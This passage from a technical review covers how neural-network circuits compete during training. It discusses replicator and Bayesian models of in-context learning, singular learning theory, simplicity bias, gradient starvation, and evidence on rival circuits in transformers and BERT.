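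This sharing helps in-context learning form. Singh and colleagues trained a network on prompts whose labels were reassigned each time, so that only in-context learning could work. The network got stuck on a long plateau, but it learned quickly when its second layer was taken from a network that had ended up using constrained recall. So in-context learning appeared sooner when a rival strategy was available than when it was the only one that worked.

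That second layer came from a network that had earlier used in-context learning, which could have shaped the layer. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with second layers from a network that could only have learned constrained recall. Layers taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into its training still helped, but earlier and later ones did not. Once constrained recall had fully formed, in-context learning no longer appeared even on the ordinary data. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

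Their minimal model has four vectors, a, b, c and d, and target values marked with stars. Gradient descent minimises

L = (‖a\*b\*c\* − abc‖² + μ) · ‖d\*b\*c\* − dbc‖² + α‖ad‖²

where each product combines every entry of one vector with every entry of the others. The product abc stands for in-context learning and dbc for constrained recall. They share b and c, which represent the second layer. The constant μ makes constrained recall the better solution in the long run, and the term with α penalises having both a and d, since the first layer can't do both jobs. The vector d has 160 entries and the others have 20, so constrained recall takes longer to learn. In most simulations, abc formed first and then faded as d grew.

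The shared vectors are what a model of pure competition lacks. To see their effect on growth, replace each vector by a single number, write p = abc and q = dbc, and leave out the α term. The chain rule gives

dp/dt = −(b²c² + a²c² + a²b²) · ∂L/∂p − ad(b² + c²) · ∂L/∂q

The first term is the usual growth of a circuit made of three weights. The second is the change in p caused by training on q, which is zero in the Lotka–Volterra system derived earlier because each circuit there has its own weights. If a and d have the same sign, an update that strengthens constrained recall also strengthens in-context learning. In Frank's law, this coupling is an off-diagonal entry of the metric M. The coupling differs from the mutual reinforcement between circuits with negative overlap because it occurs even when both circuits correct the same errors.

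Singh and colleagues also used the model to design an intervention. With μ = 0, constrained recall has no long-term advantage, and the faster strategy wins permanently. They reasoned that in-context learning was at a disadvantage because it had to match two different pictures of the same character, while constrained recall matched a picture to a fixed label. They therefore made the matching picture identical to the one the network had to label. In-context learning then persisted in both the small networks and 12-layer transformers. The evidence is weaker for the larger networks, because even in the comparison run in-context learning had not fully faded by the end.

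### Bayes' rule as a replicator equation

A different approach ignores circuits and treats training as a process of weighing hypotheses. It is closely related to the replicator equation, because Bayes' rule has the same form. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each hypothesis Hᵢ after a piece of evidence E:

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) · P(E | Hᵢ) / P(E)

When a population reproduces in separate generations, the replicator equation becomes

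xᵢ′ = xᵢ · fᵢ / f̄

where xᵢ′ is the share in the next generation. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently pointed out the match. The probability of a hypothesis before the evidence is its share, and the likelihood P(E | Hᵢ) is its fitness. The overall probability of the evidence, P(E), is the average of the likelihoods weighted by the current probabilities, so it is the average fitness.

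For hypotheses that predict data, the fitness has a familiar meaning. As before, the average cancels from the log-ratio of two hypotheses:

log(xᵢ′/xⱼ′) = log(xᵢ/xⱼ) + log fᵢ − log fⱼ

The cross-entropy loss is the negative log-likelihood, so each example shifts the log-ratio by the difference between the two losses. If one hypothesis has a loss that is lower by 0.01 per example, the ratio shifts in its favour by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, over 1,000 examples.

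Harper notes that Bayesian inference is a special case of the replicator equation, in which the fitness of a type doesn't depend on the shares of the others. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) adds that many systems with proportional growth follow the same equation without performing inference. Circuits that compete for residual error fall outside the special case, because each circuit's fitness drops as the others remove error. In a Bayesian update, by contrast, a hypothesis gets full credit for a correct prediction even if another hypothesis already predicts the same thing.

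Like the replicator equation, Bayes' rule can't explain how a new solution forms. Adding mutation to the replicator equation allows new types but breaks the match with Bayes' rule, as Akyıldız (2017) found in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*.

### Predicting the mixture from loss and complexity

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used this Bayesian picture to predict what transformers do throughout training. They studied three kinds of task: estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn, fitting a line to noisy points, and a version of Nguyen and Reddy's labelling task. For each kind, they fixed D tasks (for example, D urns) and trained networks on prompts drawn from them.

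They compared each network with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that the prompt comes from one of the D training tasks and infers which one. The generalising predictor allows for any task of the same kind. Since the training data come from only D tasks, the memorising predictor has the lower training loss, but it is more complex because it has to store all D tasks.

The formula gives the log-ratio η of the memorising predictor's share to the generalising predictor's share after n training steps:

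η = γ · nˢ · (L_G − L_M) − (C_M − C_G)

L is each predictor's average loss on the training tasks, and C is its complexity. The network's output should then be a mixture of the two predictors, with weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on the memorising one. Early in training, when n is small, the simpler, generalising predictor dominates. The loss term grows with n, so the memorising predictor eventually takes over.

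Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs with several standard programs, taking the smallest file size and raising it to a power β. They fitted the three free parameters, γ, s and β, to networks from 11 training runs. The formula closely matched the networks' predictions, including under conditions left out of the fit. They repeated the comparison in 72 variants with different network widths, prompt lengths and task sizes. On average, R² was 0.97 for line fitting, agreement was 0.92 for labelling, and the rank correlation was 0.97 for urns.

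This is the simplest case of the replicator equation, with two types and a constant difference in fitness. Complexity sets the starting shares and loss sets the fitness. The only change is that time is measured as nˢ instead of n. Under strict Bayesian updating, the evidence would grow in proportion to n, but Wurgaft and colleagues assume that it grows more slowly, in line with the power laws by which neural network loss usually falls. The memorising predictor's share should therefore follow an S-curve when plotted against nˢ, and it did.

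Setting η to zero gives the step n\* at which memorisation takes over:

n\* = [(C_M − C_G) / (γ(L_G − L_M))]^(1/s)

If s were one half, halving the loss gap would make the wait four times as long. More training tasks mean a smaller loss gap and a larger difference in complexity, so the wait should grow faster than linearly with D. It did, although the last two measured points strayed from the predicted curve. With enough tasks, the two predictions become so similar that memorisation may never take over in practice. Wider networks memorised more readily, which the formula captured with a smaller complexity penalty β.

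These results nearly predict the winner from quantities known in advance, since one can compute both predictors' loss and complexity without training anything. But the three parameters must still come from other training runs, and they depend on the task and the network. Wurgaft and colleagues also knew both candidate solutions beforehand and tested predictions only on tasks from the training set. They regard the simple link between a predictor's compressed file size and the difficulty of building it in a transformer as a crucial limitation.

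### Complexity in singular learning theory

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) measured complexity in the network itself. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on a version of the line-fitting task whose training data contained M different lines. The general solution is ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line to the examples in the prompt and works for any line. The specialised solution compares the examples with the M stored lines.

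With up to 128 lines, the networks ended up close to the specialised solution, and with 362 or more they ended up close to ridge regression. Between 16 and 128 lines, they first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. They performed best on new lines after about 2,600 steps with 16 lines and 14,700 steps with 128. These networks had no weight decay, so Nguyen and Reddy's explanation for fading can't apply. The specialised solution had a lower loss, which is enough to explain why the networks eventually moved towards it, but not why they approached ridge regression first.

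For that, Carroll and colleagues turned to singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are models of this kind. The theory considers a Bayesian who starts with a probability spread over all possible weights and updates it on n examples. A solution then matters through the whole region of weights around it. The region's total probability Z depends on how well the weights fit and how many of them fit almost equally well:

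−log Z ≈ n · ℓ + λ · log n

where ℓ is the loss of the solution and λ is its local learning coefficient.

The second term comes from the shrinking volume of parameter settings that fit the data. In an ordinary model with d parameters, n examples determine each parameter to within about 1/√n, so this volume shrinks as n^(−d/2), and λ is d/2. In a neural network, the weights can often move in some directions without changing the output. The volume does not shrink in the same way along those directions, so λ is lower. In effect, λ counts the parameters that a solution uses, and a simple solution occupies a larger region than a complex one.

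Suppose ridge regression has a loss 0.01 higher than the specialised solution and a λ 50 lower. The Bayesian posterior favours ridge regression while 50 · log n is greater than 0.01 · n, which holds until about 54,500 examples, and favours the specialised solution after that. If the loss gap is 0.005, the switch comes at about 117,000 examples. Adding more training lines shrinks the loss gap and raises the λ of the specialised solution, and both changes delay the switch.

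Carroll and colleagues estimated λ for their trained networks by making small random changes to the weights and recording how much the loss rose on average. For networks with the specialised solution, λ increased with the number of lines and overtook the value for ridge regression at about the point where transience began, which agrees with the theory. But the estimate stopped rising beyond 32 lines, which they had not expected. They suggest that these networks may have learned the specialised solution only approximately.

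### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

The obvious objection is that ordinary training does not sample weights from a Bayesian distribution. Such a distribution covers all possible weights at once, so its probability can shift to another solution as soon as that solution becomes better. But a network has only one set of weights, and it cannot reach a better solution if no downhill path leads there.

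Carroll and colleagues accept this, but reply that earlier experiments, including one on small networks that compress data, found changes during training that are consistent with the Bayesian theory. They suspect that loss and λ also shape the path of gradient descent, through a principle that nobody has yet worked out. This is plausible, since a solution with many directions that leave the loss unchanged affects a large part of the loss surface. Wurgaft and colleagues need to assume less, because they treat training only as if it were optimal inference under certain constraints, an approach borrowed from cognitive science, and judge this account by its predictions.

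However, the Bayesian theory gets some things wrong. According to Watanabe's formula, the solution with the lower loss should always win eventually. But Carroll and colleagues found that their networks trained on 362 or more lines never left ridge regression. They suggest limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to change late in training, or a real difference between training and Bayesian inference as possible explanations, but could not settle which was right.

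Grokking is another difficulty because the memorising circuit and the rule fit the training data equally well, so the loss terms cancel and both formulas predict the simpler solution from the start. If the rule is simpler, neither formula can explain why a network would memorise first. Carroll and colleagues point out that smaller terms missing from the formula could make a difference.

Even where the Bayesian formulas fit well, complexity may only be a proxy for learning speed. A predictor that has to store more tasks takes longer to learn, so a race between circuits would often produce the same order. The two accounts disagree about single runs near the threshold. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues does not depend on the starting weights, so it predicts the same mixture for every run. Nguyen and Reddy found that the starting weights determined whether a run learned from context or never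 did, as expected when one circuit can remove the error that drives another's growth.

The plateau that Singh and colleagues observed is even harder to explain as a weighing of evidence. Prompts that only in-context learning can solve are stronger evidence for it than prompts that both strategies can solve, yet the network learned more slowly from them. A Bayesian could answer that these formulas apply only after both solutions have formed, and Wurgaft and colleagues do restrict theirs in this way. The formulas then describe which existing solution dominates, so the training dynamics must explain the order in which solutions form.

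## Why simple features are usually learned first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple solutions before, or instead of, complex ones that fit equally well. Researchers have seen it in many kinds of network, but *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that the literature uses several definitions of simplicity that are not equivalent. To predict the outcome of a competition, it is more useful to ask what advantage the simple solution has. The network may learn it faster. It may need smaller weights for the same output, which is the efficiency that matters in grokking. Or more settings of the weights may produce it, which makes training more likely to find one. These advantages can belong to different solutions.

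### How long a feature takes to learn

A feature is any property of the input that helps to predict the answer, such as the colour of an animal in a photograph. In the two-layer linear network described earlier, a feature's strength w follows dw/dt = 2w(s − w), where s is the feature's correlation with the target. While w is far below s, this is nearly dw/dt = 2sw, so w grows from its starting strength w₀ as w₀e^(2st). Setting this equal to s gives the time at which the full solution is halfway up:

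t ≈ ln(s/w₀) / (2s)

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) shows that the whole rise takes about twice as long, or ln(s/w₀)/s. For small starting weights, this is roughly ln(1/w₀)/s, where s is the correlation.

Correlation therefore affects how soon a feature is learned much more than its starting value does. In the earlier example, where both features started at one millionth, the feature with half the correlation took nearly twice as long to reach half its final value. To get there at the same time as the other feature, it would have had to start about 500 times higher.

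In a one-layer network, a feature's strength starts at zero and follows s(1 − e^(−t)), so every feature reaches half its final strength after 0.69 units of time, whatever its correlation. Adding a second layer produces the clear order of learning.

A "simple" distinction here is just one that covers a lot of the data, and the formula has no term for complexity. In an example from Saxe and colleagues, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. It learns the difference between animals and plants before the difference between birds and fish, because the first accounts for more of the properties and so has a larger s.

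### Gradient starvation

A linear network with uncorrelated features eventually learns all of them. But when two features predict the same answers, the network may never properly learn the slower one, because the faster one removes the error that would have trained it. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this, in a model where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

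The effect is large with cross-entropy loss. For a yes-or-no question, the gradient from an example is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the logit in favour of the right answer. This factor is 0.5 at the start. Once the first feature has raised m to 5, the factor is 0.0067, and the network learns the second feature about 75 times more slowly than it would have at the start. At m = 10, learning is about 11,000 times slower.

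In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. They proved that this happens for two overlapping features of unequal strength, under cross-entropy loss and a small weight decay. Their proof assumes the kernel regime, where a feature's growth is not proportional to its strength. Starvation can therefore occur without replicator dynamics, as long as features compete for the same residual error.

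"Modelling competition between circuits during neural network training with replicator dynamics" uses a thought experiment to illustrate why simple features are usually learned first. In a chess book, a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the book by following the arrows or by learning chess. Once it follows the arrows, it has no error left to learn chess from.

In an experiment with coloured images of handwritten digits, the network had to tell low digits from high ones. The labels were wrong for 25% of the images, so the digit's shape predicted the label only 75% of the time. Colour predicted it 80–90% of the time in the training images but only 10% of the time in the test images. Accuracy on the test images was 23.7% after ordinary training. It rose to 68.4% when Pezeshki and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits, which they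 call spectral decoupling. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0%.

The network still learned colour with the penalty. When the test images showed a colour but no digit, both networks were right just 9.4% of the time, so both had learned the misleading cue. But the penalty kept the logits small, which left enough error for the network to learn shape as well. The 68.4% figure is somewhat optimistic because all the methods in this comparison were tuned with access to the test images.

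Ordinary weight decay may not be enough to prevent starvation. In a smaller example, Pezeshki and colleagues moved two groups of points slightly so that one feature was just enough to separate them. The network then ignored the other feature, and adding weight decay, training longer or switching to Adam did not change this. Starvation can also be useful when the dominant feature is reliable on new data, because it prevents the network from fitting weaker, unreliable patterns.

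### The neural race reduction

The solution learned fastest can also be the most general one. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) studied networks with M kinds of input and M kinds of output. Each task is to turn one kind of input into one kind of output, so there are M² tasks. The layers are linear, but switches called gates turn parts of the network on or off for each example, which lets the network compute nonlinear functions. The network can give every task its own pathway or send many tasks through the same hidden weights, and both arrangements can fit the training data perfectly.

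The "reduction" in the title replaces the full training equations with a few simple ones, which are exact for suitable starting weights. They show that a shared pathway learns faster because every task that uses it adds to its gradient. For a pathway with three layers of balanced weights that serves P tasks, they imply

dw/dt = (3P^(2/3)/M²) · w^(4/3) · r

where w is the pathway's strength and r is the residual error. With ten kinds of input and ten of output, a pathway that serves all 100 tasks grows about 22 times as fast as an equally strong one that serves a single task. The exponent 4/3 is the one derived earlier for three layers, so the slower pathway hardly gets started. If both begin equally weak, the dedicated pathway has grown by only about 15% when the shared one has learned its tasks.

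Sharing is an advantage only if training covers enough of the tasks. In simulations, shared pathways won reliably once training included about 40% of the input-output combinations, and the network could then handle combinations it had never seen. The threshold was about the same for 10,000 tasks built from altered images of digits and for 1,600 tasks built from small photographs. Small starting weights were also necessary, because networks with large ones fitted the training data equally well but failed on new combinations.

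In grokking, by contrast, networks learn the general solution more slowly. This is probably because a shared pathway needs the same parts as a dedicated one and gives them more training, whereas a rule for addition needs parts that a lookup table does not. The race theory also takes the gates as given, so it can predict which pathway will win but not which pathways a network will form.

### Networks that ignore good features

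Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested how extreme the preference for simple features can be in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate two classes using that feature alone. The simplest feature was negative for one class and positive for the other, while the complex features alternated between the classes in five or seven bands. Networks could learn the complex features perfectly when the simple one was missing.

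When simple and complex features were both available, the networks used only the simple feature. In one test, the data contained one simple feature alongside 249 complex features, each of which predicted the class perfectly. Shuffling all 249 between examples did not change how well the network told the classes apart, while shuffling the simple one reduced its performance to chance. In another test, each image joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

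The formula for learning time suggests that a complex feature can be learned later because it has little or no linear correlation with the class. In a version with three bands, the complex feature is 0 for one class and −1 or 1 for the other. If −1 and 1 are equally common, the correlation is zero, so a linear unit gets no signal from the feature at first. Nonlinear neurons can combine the outer bands, but this takes time. For this version, Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer puts nearly all its useful weight on the simple feature within a fixed number of steps.

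The preference persisted even when the simple feature was the worse predictor. When the simple feature was right 95% of the time and the complex ones were always right, the networks still used only the simple feature and reached 94–95% accuracy on new data. Their training accuracy was at least 98%, higher than the simple feature allows, so they had probably memorised the exceptions, even though a complex feature would have explained them all.

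A network that combined all the features would separate the classes by a much wider margin, so small changes to the input would be less likely to cause errors. Training did not find this solution. This only suggests that training can favour circuits that are learned quickly over more efficient ones, because efficiency here means producing large logits for a given weight norm, which is not the same as having a wide margin in the input.

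These experiments use artificial data because it is hard to say what counts as a feature in ordinary photographs, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. The paper rigorously defines simplicity bias and establishes it for networks with one hidden layer.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated how well a feature predicts the answer from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. They built inputs from two features, one right 90% of the time and the other 85%, and made the less predictive one 64 times larger. Networks relied on the larger feature more than an ideal classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it even more.

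In their theory, a wide two-layer network with ReLU neurons relies more on the feature with the larger product of a, its size in the input, and μ, a measure of how well it predicts. For features that are right 90% and 85% of the time, μ is 1.28 and 1.04. The network therefore relies more on the less predictive feature once that feature is about 24% larger, although the rule doesn't give the size of the difference. Linear networks have no such bias in the theory and little in the experiments. Under the learning-time formula, enlarging a feature does speed up its learning in a linear network, because it raises the feature's correlation. But the network goes on to learn the other feature as well, so being first gives no lasting advantage.

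Availability also matters in photographs. When Hermann and colleagues trained networks to recognise birds against land or water, the networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made them rely more on the bird. However, networks do not always learn a shortcut faster than the true label. On the same photographs, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports one shortcut that they learned faster and another that they learned more slowly.

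### Learning one unit at a time

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) give a more general reason why simple solutions come first. They call a solution simple if the network can express it with few units, which can be neurons, attention heads or convolutional kernels (small pattern detectors in image networks).

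A wide network can behave like a narrower one. If two of its neurons have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. Zhang and colleagues proved that for every point where a narrow network's gradient is zero, a wider network has matching points where its gradient is also zero. Many of these points are saddles, where the loss still falls in some directions. Training from small weights can pass close to one saddle after another, adding one or a few units each time. The loss then falls in steps with long plateaus between them.

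Depending on the network, the units separate because of either the data or their starting weights. In linear networks, all neurons grow fastest along the direction with the strongest correlation in the data, so they act as a single unit. If the next correlation is half as large and the weights start at about 0.001, the second direction has reached only about 0.03 when the first is near full size. In a simplified attention layer, growth is faster than exponential, so the head whose starting weights happen to be most favorable reaches full size while the others are still near 0.001.

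Zhang and colleagues used simulations to confirm predictions that follow from this difference. Making all the correlations equal removed the later plateaus in a linear network but not in the attention layer. Adding heads shortened the plateaus in the attention layer, because the best starting values were then closer together. Adding neurons to the linear network made little difference.

Counting units cannot rank two circuits that need the same number of units, such as those for two frequencies in modular addition. Stepwise learning generally disappears with large random starting weights, and it probably doesn't occur in networks with tanh neurons, which use an S-shaped function instead of ReLU. The analysis of training covers only two-layer networks. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), a proof that covers all of training is an open problem for deeper networks.

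### How many weight settings produce each solution

The third possible advantage, which is unrelated to speed, is that more settings of the weights produce a simple solution. Suppose a network has ten weights, each with ten possible values. A solution that needs particular values for seven of the weights leaves three free, so 1,000 settings produce it. A solution that needs particular values for only four weights is produced by a million settings. If training picked at random among the settings that fit the data, it would find the second solution a thousand times as often.

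Mingard, Rees and colleagues argue in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) that real networks have a strong bias of this kind. They studied Boolean functions, which give a yes or no for every combination of yes-or-no inputs. They used the probability that random weights produce a given function as its starting probability, combined this with how well the function fits the data, and closely predicted which functions training by gradient descent would find. Random weights favoured functions with short descriptions strongly enough to offset the far greater number of complex functions. Widening the spread of the starting weights weakened the bias.

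Researchers disagree about how much training itself contributes to simplicity bias. According to *SimBa* (2024), they first attributed the bias mainly to noise in stochastic gradient descent, which steers the network away from solutions that tolerate only tiny changes to the weights. Later work found that much of the bias comes from the architecture and is present before training. Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimated how likely random weights that fit the training data were to produce each function. According to *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), these probabilities correlated well with how often training found that function.

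Training can still affect which function a network learns, even when the correlation is good. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, changing the learning rule changed how many frequencies a network used for addition, although the possible weight settings were the same. The architecture's bias can also vary. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions networks with special neurons that are biased towards complex functions instead. The count of weight settings may well predict which function a small network usually ends up with, but it doesn't predict the order in which a network learns several functions.

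### When the advantages disagree

In the two-circuit model of grokking, these advantages can conflict. The table below uses the earlier example with a weight decay of 0.01, in which the generalising circuit starts far weaker but is twice as efficient.

As an illustration, suppose the training data leave ten yes-or-no answers open. Then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions fit the data, and only one of them is the rule. Suppose also that 100 times as many weight settings produce the rule as produce each of the other functions.

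| | Memorising | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time to half strength, if trained alone | 5.4 | 9.3 |
| Sum of squared weights needed to reach the target | 4 | 2 |
| Share of the weight settings that fit, all functions together | 91% | 9% |
| Share of the weight settings that fit, per function | 0.09% | 9% |

Memorising is faster, but the rule is more efficient. Counting weight settings can support either memorising or the rule. The rule is by far the most common single function, but a random setting that fits the training data would get at least one answer that the data leaves open wrong 91% of the time, because many wrong functions also fit the data.

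The amount of data can also affect which features a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, weigh a solution's description length against the data it explains, much like the Bayesian complexity penalties for in-context learning. They predict that a network will move from a simple shortcut to a complex feature only when there is enough data to justify the longer description. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks went through the same sequence of features as an ideal compressor.

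"Simpler wins" can therefore mean three different predictions. Learning speed best predicts what a network does early in training, or permanently if the first solution removes all the error. Efficiency matters after long training with weight decay, and the number of weight settings that produce a solution matters to the extent that training resembles a random draw. Anyone who expects a solution to win because it is simple, as some people do for AI systems with hidden goals, has to specify which advantage they mean and at what stage of training.

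## Whether circuits can be counted as separate competitors

A population model needs competitors that are distinguishable, last long enough to compete, and have measurable sizes. Networks that learn modular addition come close to this, because each frequency is a distinct circuit with a measurable signal. Language models offer no ready list of circuits, and researchers who have looked for rival circuits in them disagree about whether the rivals occupy separate parts of the network.

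### Solutions built on the same attention heads

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, looked for rival circuits in BERT, an early language model, after training it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Answering yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words does well on the standard test, but fails on trick pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". BERT's accuracy levelled off early on ordinary pairs but rose much later on trick pairs, which resembles grokking.

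If one circuit had replaced another, the shortcut and the better solution should use separate parts of the network. The number of parts needed should also fall when the better solution takes over, as Merrill and colleagues found for parity. To test this, Bhaskar and colleagues removed as many parts as they could while keeping the network's output close to the original, and repeated the search with 12 random seeds. With half of the parts gone, all 12 subnetworks stayed within three percentage points of the full network on ordinary pairs, but their accuracy on one type of trick pair ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. With 70% gone, they got about three quarters of the ordinary pairs right but almost none of the trick pairs.

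Nine attention heads appeared in every one of these subnetworks, including those that did not generalise at all. Random subnetworks of the sparser kind would almost never share even one head. The nine heads were already there just before the network began to generalise. When it did, the number of parts needed to match its accuracy on trick pairs rose sharply.

Four of the nine heads link words that occur in both sentences, which the shortcut relies on. But removing three of the nine cut accuracy on pairs like the doctor and the president from 86.7% to 3.6%, while accuracy on ordinary pairs fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%. The network had apparently generalised by adding heads that use the output of the shortcut heads. Bhaskar and colleagues found similar results in two other models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, but caution that much larger models may generalise differently.

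### Two grammatical rules in one network

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran et al., 2024) found evidence closer to the competition picture. Small transformers were trained from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit both the linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary and is correct in English. The rules differ on a statement such as "The boy who can't swim can run", which the linear rule turns into "Can't the boy who swim can run?"

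Ahuja and colleagues then searched the 48 attention heads for subsets that follow either the linear rule or the hierarchical rule. A subset for the linear rule appeared after about 6,000 training steps. At about 9,000 steps, they found a subset that applied the hierarchical rule perfectly, although the whole network applied it only 5% of the time. Both subsets remained for most of the rest of training, while the whole network's behaviour moved towards the hierarchical rule. When they added examples that only the hierarchical rule fits, they could no longer find a subset for the linear rule, even after trying 128 search settings.

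There are about 280 trillion ways to keep or drop 48 heads, so a search might pick out a subset that never worked as a unit. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many analysis methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. Ahuja and colleagues ran their search on random networks and found neither rule. The search also failed on trained networks with one head per layer, although these generalised fairly well, so whole heads are not always the right unit. Even when the search finds both rules in one network, the two subsets may share heads.

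Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained networks on the same task with 50 random seeds. Every network was perfect on ordinary test sentences. On sentences where the rules differ, accuracy settled in some runs and swung back and forth throughout training in others. They measured instability as the average change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. A single clean switch from 0% to 100% in a run of 300,000 steps scores only 0.7 percentage points, so a high score means repeated reversals.

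Every stable run ended at either 0% or 100%, whatever the mix of training sentences. Mixing sentences that favour different rules made more runs unstable. In one set of experiments, the outcome also depended on how many sentence structures part of the training data contained: networks memorised with fewer than 5, were unstable with 5 to 20, and reliably settled on the hierarchical rule with 50 or more.

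The stable runs look like a population with one winner. The unstable ones are harder to fit, because gradient flow on fixed data cannot go back and forth forever. Noise from the random batches could produce the swings, since both rules give the same answers on the training questions and so neither has much of an advantage. Accuracy may also exaggerate the swings. If the two rules contribute almost equally to the logits, a shift in one rule's share from 49% to 51% can change nearly every answer. Tracking each rule's contribution to the logits would show whether the circuits grow and shrink or whether only their relative contributions shift slightly.

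### Neurons as units

If heads are too coarse, neurons may be better units. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that, when positive and negative activations are counted separately, roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features that researchers extract using separately trained tools.

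But a neuron with one job can still belong to several circuits. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that promotes the name "John" in two unrelated facts, one about a program that cracks passwords and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Training on either fact could change weights that the other depends on. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. So neurons may be good units of description, but the competitors would still be overlapping groups of neurons.

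A neuron's function can also change during training. Cammarata describes one that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A model with fixed types can't represent a competitor whose function changes as it grows. The assumption of fixed types may be safer late in training, since Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from the original training.

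### Measuring a circuit's strength

Researchers estimate a circuit's strength in three main ways, and each can give a misleading number.

Ablation means removing a circuit and measuring how much worse the network performs. This understates the contribution of circuits that can stand in for each other. Suppose two circuits each add 5 to the logit of the right answer to a yes-or-no question. The loss is 0.00005 with both, 0.007 with one and 0.69 with neither. Removing one circuit raises the loss by only about 1% as much as removing both, though each supplies half of the logit. Ablation can also overstate a circuit's contribution if other circuits depend on its output, as with the nine heads in BERT. The result also depends on what replaces the removed part. Bhaskar and colleagues used each part's average output, because setting the output to zero can disturb the rest of the network.

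Restricting the network to the chosen components tests what they can do alone, which may be very different from what they contribute to the full network. For example, the subset applied the hierarchical rule perfectly, but the full network almost always broke it. A circuit that needs input from other parts will also look weak when tested alone.

In networks trained on modular addition, researchers can project the weights onto a known basis of waves and measure the size of each frequency. But random weights also have a component at every frequency, so a nonzero signal doesn't show that a circuit exists. The signal also depends on the relative scale of the weights in different layers. Doubling the embedding and halving the weights applied to it quadruples the signal without changing the output. For most language tasks, nobody knows the right basis.

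### What can still compete when parts are shared

Circuits with some weights in common can still compete through the rest. Suppose two solutions both pass through one weight c, and each also has its own pair of equal weights. Solution i then has strength wᵢ = c · aᵢ, where aᵢ is the product of its own two weights. Write mᵢ for −∂L/∂wᵢ, the benefit of strengthening solution i. The derivation for two-weight circuits now gives

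d/dt log aᵢ = 2c · mᵢ

and, because c cancels from the ratio of the strengths,

d/dt log(w₁/w₂) = 2c(m₁ − m₂)

So the shares still follow the replicator equation, and the common weight only sets the speed.

If each solution has a single weight of its own, aᵢ grows at the rate c · mᵢ, whatever its current size, so a solution that starts with a smaller weight can catch up. Suppose c = 1, m = 0.1 for both solutions, and their own weights are 0.5 and 0.001. After one unit of time the weights are about 0.6 and 0.1, so the ratio between them has fallen from 500 to about 6. With a pair of weights each, the ratio between the solutions would have stayed at 500. Even a solution whose own weight starts at zero can grow if the common part is already in place.

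The forecast therefore depends on which parts the solutions share, but solutions that share parts can still compete. In the in-context learning experiments, for example, circuits with a shared second layer both helped and displaced each other. BERT is a harder case because the shortcut heads did not shrink away when the network generalised. The added heads seem to correct errors that the shortcut leaves, so they are better described as a circuit with negative overlap, which grows because of the earlier circuit rather than by displacing it.

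One can also treat whole strategies, rather than parts of the network, as the competitors and measure their shares at the output, as Park and colleagues did. This works even if every weight serves both strategies, but one can then no longer derive fitness from the weights and has to find it some other way.

### Fitness needs its own measurement

If fitness is defined as the growth rate measured after a run, the replicator equation fits every run and explains nothing, whatever the units are. Critics of evolutionary theory have long made the same complaint about "survival of the fittest", which is empty if "the fittest" means those that survived. Biologists can answer by estimating fitness independently of survival, for example by testing how well a wing shape works in a wind tunnel.

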